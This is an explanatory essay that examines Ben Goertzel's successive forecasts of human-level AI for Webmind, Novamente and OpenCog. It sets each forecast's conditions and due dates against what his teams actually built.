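# Ben Goertzel's forecasts of human-level AI from Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

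## What was Goertzel trying to build, and why did he think it was near?

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Since the mid-1990s he has designed a series of software systems that he expected to become as intelligent as people. In the late 1990s he often forecast that they would reach that level within months or a few years, and from 2006 on within about ten years, usually provided that someone paid for the work.

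These forecasts mix three kinds of claim: that a piece of software will be finished by some date, that Goertzel's own design will reach human level, and that somebody will build human-level AI. The first can come true even if the software isn't intelligent. The second requires his design to work, while the third can come true through people who reject his ideas. Many of his forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they hold only if a stated condition, most often funding, is met. A forecast's due date is the calendar year by which it should have come true, counted from the day he made it.

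Goertzel received a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1989. His curriculum vitae then lists posts in mathematics at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, in computer science at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, and in cognitive science at the University of Western Australia. From 1997 he worked mainly through his own companies and projects.

| Years | Project | What it was |
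| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–2001 | Webmind Inc., at first called Intelligenesis | New York company that built the Webmind AI Engine, an intended thinking machine |
| from 2001 | Novamente | Redesigned successor to the AI Engine, and the company that owned it |
| from 2008 | OpenCog | Open-source continuation of the Novamente ideas; OpenCogPrime is its AGI design and Hyperon its later rewrite |
| from 2017 | SingularityNET | Platform for AI services and AGI research that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers |

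Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of problems people can, rather than one narrow task such as chess. Human-level AI means AGI about as capable as a person. Goertzel first called it "real AI". According to his *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011), he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel takes credit for spreading the term but not for inventing it. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons and arms races. He reserved it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can stand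 in for a person in essentially any industrial or military job.

Goertzel wanted to go beyond human-level AI. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) described how a seed AI, which can improve its own program and so become steadily more intelligent, would lead to the Singularity. This idea, which he took from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is a hoped-for or feared period of extremely fast change set off by AI that exceeds human intelligence. First, somebody, most likely his own team, would build a fairly intelligent AI that people could teach. It would learn about programming and algorithms, practise on simple programs, and eventually become good enough to improve itself. He guessed that the final stage, reaching superhuman intelligence, would take a few years.

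Self-improvement comes late in this plan. Goertzel had the impression that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, wanted to use it from the very start to create the first fairly intelligent AI. Goertzel saw no good way to do that, because his team had tried to make programs learn procedures and knew how hard it was. He therefore thought people would have to design the first such AI, and he believed his theory was good enough to design it from.

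### The psynet model

The theory is the psynet model (*psy* for mind, *net* for network), which Goertzel developed in a series of books from 1993 on. *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996 or 1997, explains it to general readers. The model starts from the idea that a mind consists of abstract pattern and does not depend on any particular material. If so, the organisation that makes a brain intelligent could also make a computer, or the whole Web, intelligent.

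In this account, a mind is made up of small agents. Goertzel first called them magicians because they can transform, create and destroy one another as well as exchange messages. Most of them look for patterns in the outside world or in one another. When an agent finds a pattern, the pattern becomes a new agent, and the others can then look for patterns in it.

Although individual agents constantly come and go, groups of agents that produce one another can be stable. Suppose that A and B together make C, B and C make A, and A and C make B. Any single copy may vanish quickly, but the group keeps replacing it. Goertzel called such groups autopoietic, or self-producing, and held that thoughts, feelings and memories are groups of this kind. A memory would then be continually re-created by its agents rather than stored once like a file on a disk.

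The groups must also form a larger structure, which Goertzel called the dual network. Part of it is a hierarchy in which simple patterns combine into complex ones, and the complex ones guide the simple ones. In the visual cortex, for instance, line processing feeds shape processing, which feeds scene processing. The same agents also form a web of associations that links each item to others that resemble it or tend to occur with it, as human memory does. Goertzel compared the result to a library catalogue that keeps reorganising itself. Each topic is linked to broader, narrower and related topics, and a new subtopic makes sense only if its items are closely related to one another.

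A finite mind cannot keep every agent it makes, so it has to forget the less useful ones, which Goertzel saw as a kind of natural selection among ideas. Forgetting is also one reason a mind needs to reason. If it remembers that birds fly but has no memory of a bird falling, it has to work out that birds can fall from "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall". Finally, some agents look for a pattern in the mind as a whole, and these make up its self.

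Goertzel wrote that a network of such agents in dual-network form was "necessary and sufficient for mind". The evidence for this psynet model was thin, and he admitted that it "has not been empirically demonstrated in any specific and definitive way". He held that it fitted the full range of data from computer science, psychology, neurobiology and philosophy. But a theory this general fits most things easily, and by his own account it rarely gives enough information to solve a particular problem about a particular system. He also argued that his first software design, WebMind, proved that an intelligent Web system was possible. That proof uses the psynet model as its standard of intelligence, so anyone who doubts the model has no reason to accept the proof.

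### What he counted as intelligence

Goertzel's working definition of intelligence was "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment", which describes what a system does but not how it does it. Pei Wang, Webmind's director of research, had a companion definition that says more about the how. He defined an intelligent system as one that works and adapts with too little knowledge and too few resources, so it must meet deadlines and guess where it cannot be certain. Goertzel thought the Turing Test, in which a program has to pass for a human in written conversation, was no use as a guide to engineering. He also thought an IQ test for the AI Engine would have to wait until there were many intelligent programs of the same type to compare.

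This definition does not specify how intelligent a system must be. The goals for version 1.0 of the AI Engine included conversing in simple English, learning what its users liked, and predicting economic and political data from numbers and news. Goertzel wrote that whether such goals were complex enough for the system to count as intelligent was "a subjective decision", and he judged that they were. Yet he expected that same version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall". On his terms, then, the AI Engine could be finished and intelligent while human-level AI was still some way off, so a date for completing the engine is not a forecast of human-level AI. No outside test could have settled such questions for him. As late as September 2026, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel's curriculum vitae lists him as chairing, found no generally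 accepted empirical test for AGI.

### Why he expected quick success

Four premises carried the argument for a short wait:

1. The general principles of mind are already known.
2. A design can combine existing methods (reasoning, evolutionary learning, the finding of associations) so that intelligence emerges from their interaction.
3. Few other people are trying, so the lack of success so far says little about the difficulty.
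4. Networked computers supply enough power.

If all four hold, what remains is engineering, and engineers can draw up a schedule.

Goertzel took seriously the objection that the principles of mind were not yet known well enough, and that the only way to build a mind might be to copy the brain closely, for which neuroscience was not ready, or to rerun something like evolution, for which computers were far too slow. He answered that clues from psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy had together yielded a workable design, and that by 2001 the mapping from mind to software was "crystal clear". He reported no experiment that tested the psynet model against a rival theory. In the same article he guessed that the science of 2050 would include laws about which structures any sufficiently intelligent system must have, which implies that these laws were not known in 2001. He thought a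 few provisional results of that kind were enough to build on. That may be true, but it is a weaker position than knowing the principles.

Goertzel argued for combining methods because he objected to how other researchers divided intelligence into parts and solved each in isolation. In his experience, the best way to build a part on its own often differed from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. His design therefore had every method operate on one shared store of nodes, which represented things such as texts, concepts and procedures, and links, which represented the relations between them.

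To learn a new procedure, for example, the system finds an important goal that it is failing to meet. It uses logical inference to estimate how well its existing procedures would serve that goal, builds new candidates from pieces that worked for similar goals, and then crosses and mutates the better ones, as in evolutionary programming. Meanwhile, a process much like the spread of activation in a neural network allocates computer time among the nodes. Goertzel expected these processes, working together, to produce a coherent mind that no single module contains.

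By 2001 the team had tested and tuned modules separately, which gave this idea only piecemeal support. The settings that suited a module on its own had so far been at least acceptable in the larger system. But the software was inefficient, and Goertzel conceded that his team had not been able "to test all of them in realistic situations, or in interesting combinations". Testing the combinations mattered most because the premise is that intelligence comes from combining the modules. Goertzel has kept to the idea. In TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*, an interview from late 2024, he still wanted logical reasoning and evolutionary learning alongside neural networks.

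Goertzel used figures from Peter Voss, a freelance AI theorist, to explain why nobody had built human-level AI if it was feasible. According to Voss, 80% of AI researchers don't really want to work on general intelligence. Journals and funders push 80% of the others onto different work, and 80% of those who remain start from wrong premises. That leaves eight researchers in a thousand, nearly all of them short of resources. Because all three percentages are the same round number, they look like a rule of thumb rather than survey results.

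Goertzel also assessed the better-known projects. Cyc, which had set out to encode common sense in formal logic, no longer seemed to him to aim at an autonomous mind. He thought Cog, a robot project at MIT, might succeed, but only after decades. In his view, Japan's Fifth Generation project had tried to put all the pieces together without a theory of mind to guide it.

Goertzel was probably right that few people were trying to build human-level AI, and this weakens the inference from "nobody has done it" to "nobody soon will". But it gives no positive reason to think his own design would work. The field may also have been empty because the problem was hard. Goertzel (2007) gave that explanation himself in a talk a few years later, saying "It's just hard" as he regretted the "distressingly little research" on AGI.

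### The hardware argument

In the mid-1990s Goertzel considered the lack of computing power the most serious problem AI had ever had. He wrote that the best computers were nowhere near as powerful as a chicken's brain. Researchers had to try their ideas on toy problems, and could not tell whether a success would carry over to real problems or whether a failed idea would have worked on a bigger machine. Goertzel also expected some processes to be inefficient below a certain size and to work far better above it. He may have been right, but a designer can use the same reasoning to blame any disappointing prototype on the size of the computer.

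His way out was the Internet. No single computer of the time could support human-level intelligence, he argued, but all the computers on the Web together could. He preferred this to a purpose-built machine because of a simple calculation. Suppose that in 1996 a team sets out to wire together 100,000 of the best chips on the market, and needs three years to design, build and debug the result. If chip speed doubles every 18 months, then after *t* years the machine is worth

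100,000 ÷ 2^(*t*/1.5)

chips of the newest kind. In 1999, after two doublings, that comes to 25,000. In 2002, after four, it comes to 6,250, which Goertzel gave as "around 6,500".

The machine is no slower by the day it first runs, but it has lost three-quarters of its worth relative to newer computers, whereas the Internet keeps up as its users replace their computers. This is sound advice on how to acquire computing power, but it does not show that the Internet had enough of it, and Goertzel's own estimates were discouraging. He put the human brain at 100 billion neurons or more, and reckoned that a typical workstation could simulate some hundreds of highly simplified ones. Even at a thousand per workstation, simulating 100 billion neurons would take 100 million workstations. He thought an accurate model of one neuron would take up about one low-end workstation, which raises the number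 to 100 billion. The comparison is rough, because he did not plan to simulate a brain neuron by neuron, but he chose it himself and did not say how many machines were then on the Internet.

By 2001 the plan had shifted. The AI Engine was to run on a cluster of powerful PCs, and only work that could wait, mainly learning new procedures, would be sent to thousands or millions of machines across the Internet. Real-time conversation needed more than a few dozen PCs could provide, so Goertzel suggested putting a single supercomputer at the core of the cluster, similar to the fixed machine that his earlier calculation had counted against. He called the hardware of the day "barely adequate" for a comprehensive AI system. When critics said that computers did not yet have the processing power and memory to run his design, he replied that the complaint "scares me a little bit too", though not too much.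 His team was by then redesigning the core of the program because the existing version was probably too slow, or used too much memory, to make full use of its own code.

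## What did he forecast for Webmind, and what was built?

### Forecasts for the Web, 1996–2001

Goertzel's first forecasts were more about the Web as a whole than about any one program. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, he described three stages of the Internet (e-mail and file transfer, then the Web, then a Web full of small running programs) and expected a fourth in which pages and programs together form a mind. The Web and the programming language Java had both spread within a few years, so he thought the fourth stage would come "certainly within a matter of years". He expected the infant mind to mature over the next couple of decades, which means by about 2017 if counted from 1996 or 1997.

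Goertzel believed that WebMind, his own design, would become this mind, but his forecast didn't depend on it. He thought the Web might even become intelligent without anyone's help. The essay gave only one date for his own software: mid-1997, when the public would be able to view a prototype on his website. According to his later account, he started writing the first version in April 1997. That account doesn't mention a public showing.

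*Wild Computing* (Goertzel, 1999) collects pieces from March 1997 to March 1999. In the introduction, Goertzel firmly believed that "over the next decade", or by 2009, he and others could turn the book's ideas into Internet programs that surpass people in general intelligence. This depended on people working out and implementing the ideas, and he did not mention money. In the chapter on the global brain, he put the first phase of an intelligent Web five to twenty years away, between about 2004 and 2019. His ten-year forecast for AI beyond human level was in print well before the Novamente period.

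The last book of the period, *Creating Internet Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2001), came out on 31 December 2001. In the extracts on the website organism.earth, Goertzel predicts that the Internet will "soon enough" be a self-organising intelligent system, but he gives no year. In a review, Carl Henning Reschke described the book as a vision and "the beginnings of its implementation".

### The first engine, 1997–1999

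The implementation had by then taken four years. Goertzel (2001) described it in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a week after the company closed. He had first tried to program the psynet model in 1994, in the programming language Haskell, but the program did little except use up the computer's memory. By his account, the theory ruled out some wrong ways to build a thinking machine and suggested a general direction.

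In early 1997 he moved from Australia to the United States to start a company, and that April he began again in Java. In September Ken Silverman, a friend from his student days and one of the six founders, took over most of the programming. The company had almost no money until early 1998, when the family of Lisa Pazer, another founder and a former Wall Street analyst, put in enough to last about three months. The founders accepted that the thinking machine might not be ready by then, so they planned to support themselves by using pieces of the unfinished engine to predict financial markets.

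The money let Goertzel hire specialists in reasoning and language, and the early system soon found correlations between news trends and market movements. But experiments with it also showed that making the program run well across many machines was a big job in itself, and that a really smart system would need billions of agents rather than a small set.

In 1999 the team therefore shifted from the framework in which agents interact to the agents themselves. It grouped them into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. As the modules began to work together, the team concluded that "Real intelligence was just around the corner!" Goertzel recalled this with some irony in 2001, and said the enthusiasm had spread to the businesspeople.

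In 1999 the team had a detailed understanding of how the parts should fit together, but no program that could hold a conversation or learn a new subject. Funding was plentiful enough early that year that the founders were trying to persuade venture capitalists to invest less than they offered. The obstacle was the code, which broke down as the agents grew more complex, and Goertzel decided to rewrite the core of the system from scratch.

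### The rewrite and version 0.5

He gave the job to the company's office in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, which Cassio Pennachin ran. Pennachin had answered an online job advertisement in 1998 as a 21-year-old student and offered to work for a month without pay. In the autumn of 1999 and early 2000, his group and the older American staff built a new engine that was similar to the old one but better engineered.

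The team had the most trouble with language. They had hoped the system would learn English by extracting patterns from texts, and when this worked badly they turned to databases in which linguists had written out the rules. Goertzel thought these rules were acceptable only if the system could revise them from its own experience, so the plan changed, and even a complete engine would start out as a baby that people would have to teach.

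The team called this pupil Baby Webmind. Goertzel described how a person would teach it by talking to it in a chat window, pressing buttons to reward or punish it, and entering their own emotions. Its world would consist of files and directories, on which it could perform several dozen operations. It would try to raise an internal happiness value, which would rise when its teachers were happy, it discovered something interesting, or someone pressed the reward button.

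Goertzel conjectured that it would come to understand human talk by analogy with this world. Moving to a new house, for example, would resemble moving a file from one directory to another. This part did not work yet in April 2001, but he thought it might in a few months.

By the end of 2000 the team had stopped inventing new kinds of agents and written nearly all the code. Its members could go through a psychology textbook and explain how the design accounted for each aspect of the mind. Goertzel took this as a sign that the design was final and the engineering basically done. But a design can have a component for every chapter of a textbook even if none of those components works well.

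Version 0.5 followed at the start of 2001. For the first time all the modules ran together across many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links, in more than 750,000 lines of Java. It had two faults, which Goertzel called small with his tongue in his cheek:

- It had hundreds of interacting parameters. Some governed how speculative its reasoning was, others the flavour of its associations, others the simulated evolution or the traffic between machines.
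- It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously.

Each fault made the other worse, because the team had to run the system many times to find good settings, and each run took too long. Even a hundred parameters with two possible values each allow 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. No one would try them all, and tuning parameters one at a time is unreliable where they interact.

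A Brazilian engineer then rewrote the most critical parts of the thought process in about 5,000 lines of C, which usually ran faster than Java at the time. Goertzel expected this and other design changes to speed the system up by several orders of magnitude, citing the team's own experiments. If he was right, the gain would have more than made up a shortfall of a few hundred times. It would also have made tuning practical, though it could not guarantee that good settings existed. The rewrite also shows that the figure of 750,000 lines is a poor measure of progress towards a mind, since most of those lines handled tasks like communication between machines and reading parameters from files.

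### What the company sold

The name Webmind covered both the thinking machine and ordinary business software, so a launch date for "Webmind" did not always refer to the thinking machine. In a trade report, John Rogers described a Webmind product that would analyse text from company networks and the Internet and was due to launch commercially early the next year. The company's own paper, Goertzel's *WebMind*, presented Webmind as business intelligence software that develops its own "digital intuition".

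The first product, the Market Predictor, combined news analysis with numerical forecasting. The AI Engine analyzed the text at first, but the team then built a simpler system that could do this without the engine. Webmind reported in spring 2001 that the Predictor was running a small hedge fund at a healthy profit, but it was almost impossible to sell because so many other people claimed they could beat the market.

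The company next tried to pick out the worthwhile messages on financial message boards. It began by showing readers the messages that were useful for the Market Predictor's forecasts. This worked badly, because a hundred complaints about Microsoft might help predict its share price without being worth reading. A separate program for sorting texts grew into the Webmind Classification System. Its customers included the American office of a large Swiss bank and a firm that reported what people were saying online about particular companies.

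According to Goertzel, the Classification System was 98% accurate, while rival products were 40–60% accurate. He did not describe the test behind these figures. Even if the figures are right, sorting documents is a narrow task, and the system used only pieces of the engine's code. Version 0.5 of the engine was too slow and needed too many machines for most products. The team therefore had the engine export rules about how words and concepts are related, which the search and classification products used much like a thesaurus. This gave the engine a practical use, but the products' sales, good or bad, would not have been evidence about general intelligence.

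### Collapse and diagnosis

In April 1999 Intelligenesis appointed Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange trading at the bank UBS, as chief executive (Intelligenesis, 1999). He and his associates paid many of the bills from then on. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, but it pulled out after eight months of negotiation. Siciliano and his associates then arranged another funding round, but most of it fell through when one investor became involved in a minor scandal. Meanwhile the dot-com firms that might have bought the products were laying off staff. Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001.

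Webmind once had 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil. Its AI team had 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. After the closure, Webmind said that more than 30 people in Brazil and a handful in New York were still working, many of them without pay.

Goertzel called it a cop-out to blame everything on luck. He thought the company had needed a more attractive product made from parts of the engine, better marketers, and a way to get useful pieces out of the AI code. It had also learned too late to charge customers for the weeks its engineers spent helping them.

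He also admitted that he had underestimated the main task. He wrote that real machine intelligence "was taking longer than I'd initially projected" and that it should have been obvious from the start that the work could take several years. He had built simple prototypes before but had no experience of large-scale software engineering. He did not state the original schedule exactly, but when he imagined the team succeeding as fast as it had planned, he pictured a program that could converse at a human level in early 1999, after one year of funded work.

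Goertzel did not accept that slow progress had caused the company to fail. Cycorp, the company behind the Cyc project, had been working since 1984 without producing a thinking machine, and it was still in business. He also did not think his team could have worked faster, because research involves pursuing some approaches partway before abandoning them. In creative research, he wrote, "you can hardly ever be sure about anything".

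This is a fair defence of the team, but it weakens his forecasts. Someone who can't tell in advance which paths are dead ends can't say with much confidence when the work will finish, yet he was giving potential funders a schedule that same month.

### Was the engine three-quarters finished?

Goertzel described what the company left behind as "a wonderful ¾ finished thinking machine". He didn't explain the fraction, but it roughly fits his own dates. April 1997 to April 2001 is 48 months, and he expected the first full version to take another 18 to 24, so measured by time the work was 67–73% complete.

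Goertzel expected human-level AI to take about two years longer than the first full version. By his estimate it was therefore 42 to 48 months away, and on the same reckoning the work was only 50–53% complete. Webmind blurred the distinction between the two when it announced that the engine would "display true human-level intelligence" once complete. An investor who read that and then heard "three-quarters finished" would have thought the company was much closer to human-level AI than Goertzel did.

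Even the lower figure takes his estimate of the remaining time for granted, and there are good reasons not to. Goertzel listed three obstacles between version 0.5 and version 1.0:

1. The program had to become faster and use less memory.
2. It needed knowledge. The team had devised a formal language called KNOW in which people could write out common-sense facts and useful actions for it.
3. Its parameters needed tuning. Because the system was so complex, the team ended up tuning and debugging at the same time, and it was hard to tell a bad setting from a faulty program.

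The next step was to teach the system. Speeding up code is ordinary engineering that a good team can often estimate, but nobody could estimate how long it would take to get the modules to learn together, because nobody had done it. In Goertzel's theory, intelligence came from that cooperation. The fraction is plausible as a measure of how much of the planned code existed, but it is a poor measure of progress toward a mind.

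Goertzel replied to such doubts with a story. In it, engineers building the world's first rocket run out of money when they only have to put on the nosecone. Their backers point out that the rocket doesn't fly, and the engineers answer that of course it doesn't, because it isn't finished.

The comparison is fair in that an unfinished machine can fail to work without being a bad machine. But it depends on the machine flying once it is assembled, which the backers have reason to doubt. The engineers in the story also expect to rework some of the ignition to avoid explosions, and they consider this no big deal.

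In Goertzel's favour, the people who worked on the engine knew the code and had more faith in the project than outsiders did. Several dozen stayed on without pay. But in 1999, and again at the end of 2000, they had also thought they were close to succeeding. Two of the technical staff found the engine too complicated and left to build their own thinking machines. One of them said he would do it in three months.

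### The schedule of April 2001

Before the company failed, Webmind had planned to complete the AI Engine in mid-2002. Afterwards Goertzel gave a new schedule on the assumption that someone would fund the remaining team. If the money had come at once, the due dates would have been these:

| What he expected | When | Due date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version, able to converse and to learn from experience | within 18–24 months | October 2002 to April 2003 |
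| Version competitive with people overall | within a couple of years of the first | late 2004 to spring 2005 |
| Version dramatically smarter than people | within a few more years | about 2007–08, if "a few" means three |
| Internet as a whole becomes a coherent mind | no more than ten years | 2011 |

The first row is a forecast of a finished program, and the next two concern the intelligence of his own design. He said there "may be" a version that competes with people and, more confidently, that there "will probably be" one that far exceeds them a few years later. The last row is about the Internet mind, which many AI systems, not all of them his, would bring about by interacting. He did not make this forecast conditional on funding. He said that nobody could really tell how far off the Internet mind was, but that it would be cowardly not to give an estimate.

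About two months later he revised the paper. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) now expected the first version in 9 to 24 months, "depending on various factors", or between about March 2002 and June 2003. The earliest date had moved forward by seven months. In April he had expected to improve the existing software gradually, but now he did not know whether the team would adapt it or write an entirely new program.

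He argued that this hardly mattered, because what the team had learned about the design was more valuable. That may well be true, and programmers often write a second version faster than the first. But if the code was expendable, the amount already written was no longer a reason to think the machine was nearly finished.

On 23 June 2001, in *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) invited investors to back a new firm that would apply Webmind's technology to data on genes and proteins. The team never completed version 1.0 of the AI Engine, and Goertzel went on to a redesigned system, Novamente.

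## What did he forecast for Novamente and OpenCog, and what was built?

Novamente began with the few people who kept working after Webmind closed. In *New Novamente team members sought*, posted to a mailing list on 28 February 2002, Goertzel (2002) asked readers to join them for shares in the company rather than a salary. The team had eight members, mostly in Brazil, who divided their time between the thinking machine and data-mining products they could sell. Goertzel estimated they had implemented about 20% of the system. He wrote that it could do some interesting data mining, but not "a lot of Real-AI-ish things".

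He expected this team to finish implementing and testing the system in three to five years, between February 2005 and February 2007. He thought another five to ten excellent people could cut that to one or two years, or between February 2003 and February 2004 if they joined at once. These dates were for finished software, but Goertzel also believed that the finished system would be a real AI, and a seed AI able to start a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise beyond human intelligence. In 2001 he had allowed a couple of years between the first full version of the Webmind engine and one that could compete with people, but in 2002 he mentioned no such interval.

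The forecast of three to five years assumed the same team with the same division of its time, so unlike most of Goertzel's later forecasts, it did not depend on new money. It also fit the team's pace. The team had done 20% of the work in the eleven months since Webmind closed, and at that rate the other 80% would take 44 months, a little under four years. But this calculation assumes that the remaining parts would be no harder than the early ones and would run together without trouble. Work on the Webmind engine had stalled at getting its parts to run together.

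### A simpler design

Novamente kept Webmind's central idea of having several methods of thinking work on one shared network of nodes and links. Goertzel (2004), in *Ben vs. the AI academics*, blamed Webmind's troubles on a theory of cognition so complex that it led to software too large to maintain and tune. He wanted Novamente to have the simplest design from which all the phenomena of mind would emerge. By contrast, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had recently advised researchers to make their theories as complex as possible until they understand human-level intelligence, so as not to leave anything out.

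The software also had a different shape. Webmind was a decentralised population of agents meant to spread across the Internet, and Goertzel later concluded that the technology of the time could not support an AGI of that kind. Novamente was more structured, as he recalled in Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*. Three methods did most of its thinking, and he explained them in an interview with Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*:

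- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) combine formal logic with probability theory, so that the system can reason from statements that are only probably true.
- MOSES learns small programs by a kind of evolution. It builds a statistical model of the programs that have done well and uses it to generate new ones. It grew out of a doctoral thesis by Moshe Looks.
- Economic attention allocation treats computing resources as scarce goods, and decides which pieces of knowledge and which procedures deserve them.

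Goertzel thought any one of these methods could in principle produce a thinking machine, but none could do so alone on a real computer. The number of combinations to search grows exponentially as problems get more complex. Suppose a reasoning program has ten possible inferences at each step. To find a conclusion ten steps away, it may have to search 10^10 (ten billion) chains. If the other methods can rule out seven of the ten inferences at every step, only 3^10 (about 59,000) chains remain.

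Novamente's design relied on reducing the search in this way. For example, MOSES would prune the tree of possible inferences, and knowledge from long-term memory would guide the search for programs. Goertzel came to call this cooperation "cognitive synergy". The arithmetic is sound, but pruning helps only if the choices it discards are wrong, and identifying those can be as hard as the original problem. Experiments would have to show whether the methods could do this for one another.

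He nonetheless told Nason, "Basically, we got the AGI design right," and added that he knew of nobody else who had. Outsiders could hardly check this. In 2002 he had written that no one outside the project knew enough to assess the design, and newcomers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read it. Five years later the main description was a 350-page manuscript, and he still could not decide whether to publish it. The team had presented papers at academic conferences, but he conceded that they did not describe the design fully.

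### A baby in a simulated world

Novamente's infant AI had a simulated body, whereas the one planned for Webmind would have lived among files and directories. By 2004 the team was working on AGI-SIM, an open-source simulated world, and by 2006 it was using one based on a video-game engine, in which the AI controlled one humanoid figure and a human teacher controlled another. The AI and the teacher could also talk in a chat window. The artificial baby was meant to learn everything from its own experience and its teachers, passing through stages like those the psychologist Jean Piaget described in children. A simulation cost less than a robot and suited a team spread over two continents.

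Goertzel (2007) described the first results in a talk published early that year. He must have given it in the second half of 2006, because he said a May 2006 workshop had taken place "this past May". The team was mostly working on fetch and on object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. Goertzel called this "very, very simple stuff". The simulation had bugs, the figure walked awkwardly, and the team had not done much with language learning.

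This is a long way from human level, since dogs also fetch sticks and look for hidden toys. A program in a simulated world may even have an easier job than a dog, because it can get the ball's position directly from the simulation instead of having to see it. To show progress towards general intelligence, the team needed to get the figure to do much harder tasks with the same learning methods and little new programming.

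Paid work drew the company away from its long-term aim. Parts of Novamente went into projects for the US National Institutes of Health and for Army intelligence, but these customers needed fairly simple pattern mining and language analysis, and none wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself. In 2004 a team member, Mike Ross, hand-coded a language module because a commercial project needed one. Goertzel expected Ross to replace it during 2005 with one that learned. Judging by his 2006 talk, most of that work was still to be done. In early 2007 the company gave up general consulting to focus on characters for virtual worlds, which were closer to its long-term aim.

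### The dates he gave in 2006 and 2007

The talk contains one forecast for each of two routes to AGI and a third for Novamente. A fourth comes from another title of the same year, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", which Goertzel recalled at a conference covered by the American magazine The New Atlantis (2009). The interview with Nason, published on 20 October 2007, adds two more.

| When | What he expected | Condition | Due date |
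| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Novamente becomes an AGI: "It could happen in five years from now" | Enough funding, and "everything went right" | 2011 |
| 2006 | A positive Singularity in ten years | That people really tried | 2016 |
| 2006 | Somebody "could quite possibly" achieve powerful AGI by computer science | A concerted effort to fund the field | 2020 |
| 2006 | Somebody achieves AGI by emulating the human brain | That no other route gets there first and speeds up the work | about 2040 |
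| 2007 | A Singularity is "not an absurdity" | A concerted focus from then on | about 2015 |
| 2007 | A Singularity "should be patently achievable" | The same | 2020 |

Only the first row is about his own design alone. Researchers with no connection to Novamente could also fulfil the 2020 forecast for AGI, provided they did not copy the brain. Goertzel thought brain emulation was the safer route but slow, since neuroscientists did not yet understand higher cognition at all. He thought computer science was riskier ("Maybe we're not smart enough," he said) but could move quickly because researchers did not have to wait for a map of the brain.

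He told the audience that 2020 was a number "not quite out of a hat" and that he had no time to explain his reasons, though he remarked that "twenty, twenty" had a nice ring to it. He also warned that it is easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take. That warning applies even more to his own five-year figure, which was for a much less familiar kind of software.

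Funding is a measurable condition, although in the talk he didn't say how much would be enough. The condition that "everything went right" meant the forecast could hardly turn out false, because if Novamente was not an AGI by 2011, something had evidently gone wrong.

In the interview he explained how a Singularity could follow so soon. The team would put the AGI into an online world such as Second Life, where potentially millions of people could teach it. His "gut feeling" was that it would learn faster than a human child and might become an artificial scientist within years rather than decades. It would then read advanced computer science and learn to improve itself. In the 1990s he had expected hardware to be the limit, but he now thought success depended on having the right design and teaching it long enough. He said most earlier AGI projects had failed because their concepts were wrong,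 "not because of insufficient hardware or lack of funding". There was not yet any evidence from teaching on that scale, and the team's artificial infant was still learning tasks at the level of playing fetch.

Goertzel opened his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit by saying that he had seven years left, which kept the due date at 2016. But his ten-year forecast had been conditional on people really trying, and he ended the talk by appealing for money and C++ programmers. If the effort had not yet begun, there were still ten years to go. By counting down anyway, he treated a conditional forecast as a fixed date, though perhaps only to give the talk a good opening.

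Three years into the countdown, Goertzel's showpiece was a virtual pet. He showed the audience two women, both avatars of Brazilian programmers, playing with a dog in Second Life. He also used a simulation to explain how a program might resolve ambiguous language. The New Atlantis's reporter was unimpressed, writing that AI researchers had been attempting this since the field began and that he was waiting for some sign of new progress. He was blogging during the talk, so his post is a first impression rather than a technical review.

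### How complete was Novamente?

Goertzel said in 2006 that the team was "maybe 40 percent complete" in implementing Novamente. Under the 2002 schedule, it should have been finished or nearly finished by then. If the percentages are taken at face value, the team had gone from 20% to 40% in four to five years. At that pace, the remaining 60% would take three times as long, or about 13 to 15 years, and Novamente would be complete around 2020.

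To finish by 2011 instead, the team had to work almost three times as fast. This was not an unreasonable hope, since Novamente had been "a kind of spare-time background project" since 2001, and three people began working on it full time only in 2006. In 2002 Goertzel had expected five to ten recruits to speed up the work by about the same factor.

The estimate is only as reliable as the two percentages, both of which came from Goertzel. They may not refer to the same plan. If the design grew between 2002 and 2006, the 20% of 2002 would have been a smaller share of the later plan, and the team had written more than the figures suggest. Most importantly, like the "¾" of the Webmind engine, the percentages measure how much of the planned software existed, not how intelligent it was.

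### OpenCog and its roadmaps

In 2002 Goertzel said he was not making Novamente open source because investors would be nervous and the team did not have time to manage volunteers. By October 2007 he was considering an open-source project with the Singularity Institute, and OpenCog followed in 2008, starting from code that Novamente released. OpenCog's AGI design, OpenCogPrime, used the same main methods as Novamente (PLN, MOSES and economic attention allocation), all working on a shared network called the AtomSpace.

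OpenCog's roadmap for 2009–2011 had two phases. At the end of Phase 1, a figure in a virtual world would hold simple English conversations about what it saw and did. In one example, a person hides a ball under a red cup before a newcomer called Bob arrives, then asks OpenCog which cup Bob would name. OpenCog should answer that it doesn't know, because Bob didn't see where the ball went. In Phase 2, the figure would watch Bob and a friend play catch, then build the two players out of blocks and act out the game with a small ball. The developers aimed for roughly the level of a young child within this virtual world. They stressed that the system had to do such things robustly and flexibly, not just in a few rehearsed examples.

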